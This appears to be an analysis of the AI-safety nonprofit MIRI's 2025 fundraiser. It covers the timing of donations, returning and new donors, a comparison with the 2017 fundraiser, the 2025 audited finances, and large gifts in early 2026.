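The fundraiser looked even weaker for most of December. MIRI received $514,853 before Christmas Day, less than a third of what it needed for the full match. The other $1,287,584 came on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day. By these figures, MIRI began 31 December about $380,000 short of the full match.

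Many Americans give to charity in late December because the tax year is ending, so some of this rush would have happened anyway, though the match probably added to it. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6M, almost exactly the amount needed to earn the full match. MIRI counted the remaining $200,000 or so later, as it processed pledges, mailed cheques and matching payments from donors' employers.

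The fundraiser also tested support for MIRI's new strategy. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the direct donations, and 195 new donors, who gave 38%. Returning donors gave an average of about $7,200, and new donors about $3,500. MIRI described them all as small donors, though around 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more.

About as many people donated as in 2018, when there were 348 donors, and about a third more than in 2019, when there were 259. Apart from any who gave anonymously, at most 155 of the 2019 donors gave again in 2025, so at least 40% did not. This is weak evidence that they disliked the new strategy, because people stop giving for many reasons over six years, especially to a charity that has stopped asking. MIRI replaced them with new donors, and the publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book may have helped.

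A MIRI employee wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that MIRI had posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly for the small number of readers already interested in efforts like MIRI's.

### Was this MIRI's strongest fundraiser?

MIRI called the total "the strongest fundraising outcome in MIRI's history". The only close competitor is the 2017 fundraiser.

| | 2017 | 2025 |
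|---|---|---|
| Total with the match | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |
| Matching money | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Total without the match | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |
| Donors | 358 | about 350 |
| Total as a share of the year's spending | about 120% | 44% |

The 2025 total is 36% higher than the 2017 total with the match and 18% lower without it. Counting the match is fair because the 2017 total also included projected matching funds from the poker players' campaign, as MIRI noted on its 2017 fundraiser page. MIRI's claim is therefore correct, but the 2025 total is higher only because one funder offered a much larger match.

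(MIRI's records of 2017 vary slightly. MIRI later valued the poker players' match at $295,899, and MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) counted 341 donors. Neither difference changes the comparison.)

The 2017 fundraiser was also more valuable to MIRI at the time, since the 2025 total covered only about five months of spending.

MIRI suggested that weak cryptocurrency markets in late 2025 may have reduced donations. It recorded only $118,510 in cryptocurrency donations in all of 2025, compared with about $1.65M in the 2017 fundraiser alone. Donations in ordinary money were roughly $1.7M, about twice the $850,000 given in 2017. Some of that money may have come from people who sold cryptocurrency before giving.

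Prices may be only part of the explanation. Buterin, MIRI's best-known cryptocurrency donor, had the same total on the donor list MIRI updated in April 2026 as he had in November 2021. He had apparently given MIRI nothing more in over four years, though MIRI was not asking for money for most of that time.

### MIRI's finances at the end of 2025

MIRI spent $7,655,642 in 2025, according to the audited accounts. This was 8% more than the $7.1M it had forecast on 1 December. Its December forecast had also been too low the year before. Its net assets fell from $15.2M to $12.4M, even though its investments earned $1.8M. The remaining $12.4M would last about a year and a half at $8M a year.

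MIRI started 2025 with little cash, so it sold $5.7M of investments during the year to help pay its bills. At the end of the year, donor restrictions applied to only $195,310 of its net assets, because the time restriction on the MKR money had ended. MIRI spent only $86,223 on fundraising that year.

MIRI says the fundraiser brought in $3.40M, but it recorded only $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants for all of 2025, or $2.29M together. At least $1.1M of the fundraiser total must therefore be missing from the 2025 figures.

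The most likely explanation is that MIRI recorded the match in 2026. It had $12.15M in financial assets at the end of 2025. Subtracting the $1.80M in direct donations leaves $10.35M, close to the $10M it had expected to hold if it raised nothing more. If the $12.15M had also included the match, subtracting both would leave only $8.75M. This check is rough because the $10M was a rounded forecast.

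Even then, the direct donations exceed the year's contributions by about $331,000. MIRI may have recorded some of them as grants, such as those made through donor-advised funds, which hold money that people have set aside for charity. Neither the recap nor the accounts give enough detail to reconcile the figures.

### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI missed its $6M target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January, an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9M to close the gap, which MIRI had first put at about $2.8M. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10M.

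| Source of the new money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors | $1.8M | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6M | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% |
| Total | $16.3M | 100% |

Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as all the December donors together. He had already funded MIRI through Open Philanthropy. On MIRI's published donor list, Open Philanthropy's total rose by only about $1.1M between November 2021 and April 2026, to $15.9M. Moskovitz's gift was about nine times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in that period.

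MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the two gifts together had "roughly tripled our reserves", which somewhat overstates the increase. Adding $16.3M to the $10M it had expected to hold gives about $26M, or 2.6 times as much. If MIRI recorded the match in 2026, the audited accounts give nearly the same total, with $12.15M in financial assets plus the match and the two gifts coming to $26.6M. Neither calculation subtracts what MIRI spent in the first months of 2026.

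The increase was still very large. At $8M a year, $26M would last a little over three years, well beyond MIRI's two-year goal. At $10M a year, it would last about two years and seven months, so the gifts also took MIRI past what it had hoped to reach with its stretch target. MIRI expected the money to make it more confident about hiring and starting ambitious projects.

### Fundraising in late 2026

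In early December 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's updates page included policy memos, a giveaway of 1,000 e-book copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. None was about a fundraiser.

MIRI had also started an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction. The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, passed on a report that the campaign would include cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. rcc welcomed the investment but doubted that the advertisement would convince people new to the subject, because it did not define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would be dangerous.

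Whether MIRI needs another fundraiser depends on how much it has spent on work like this. If it spends $8M in 2026, it will end the year with about $18M before any new donations or investment returns, enough for more than two years at that rate. If it spends $10M and plans to keep spending that much each year, it will have about $16M, which is $4M short of its goal of two years' spending.
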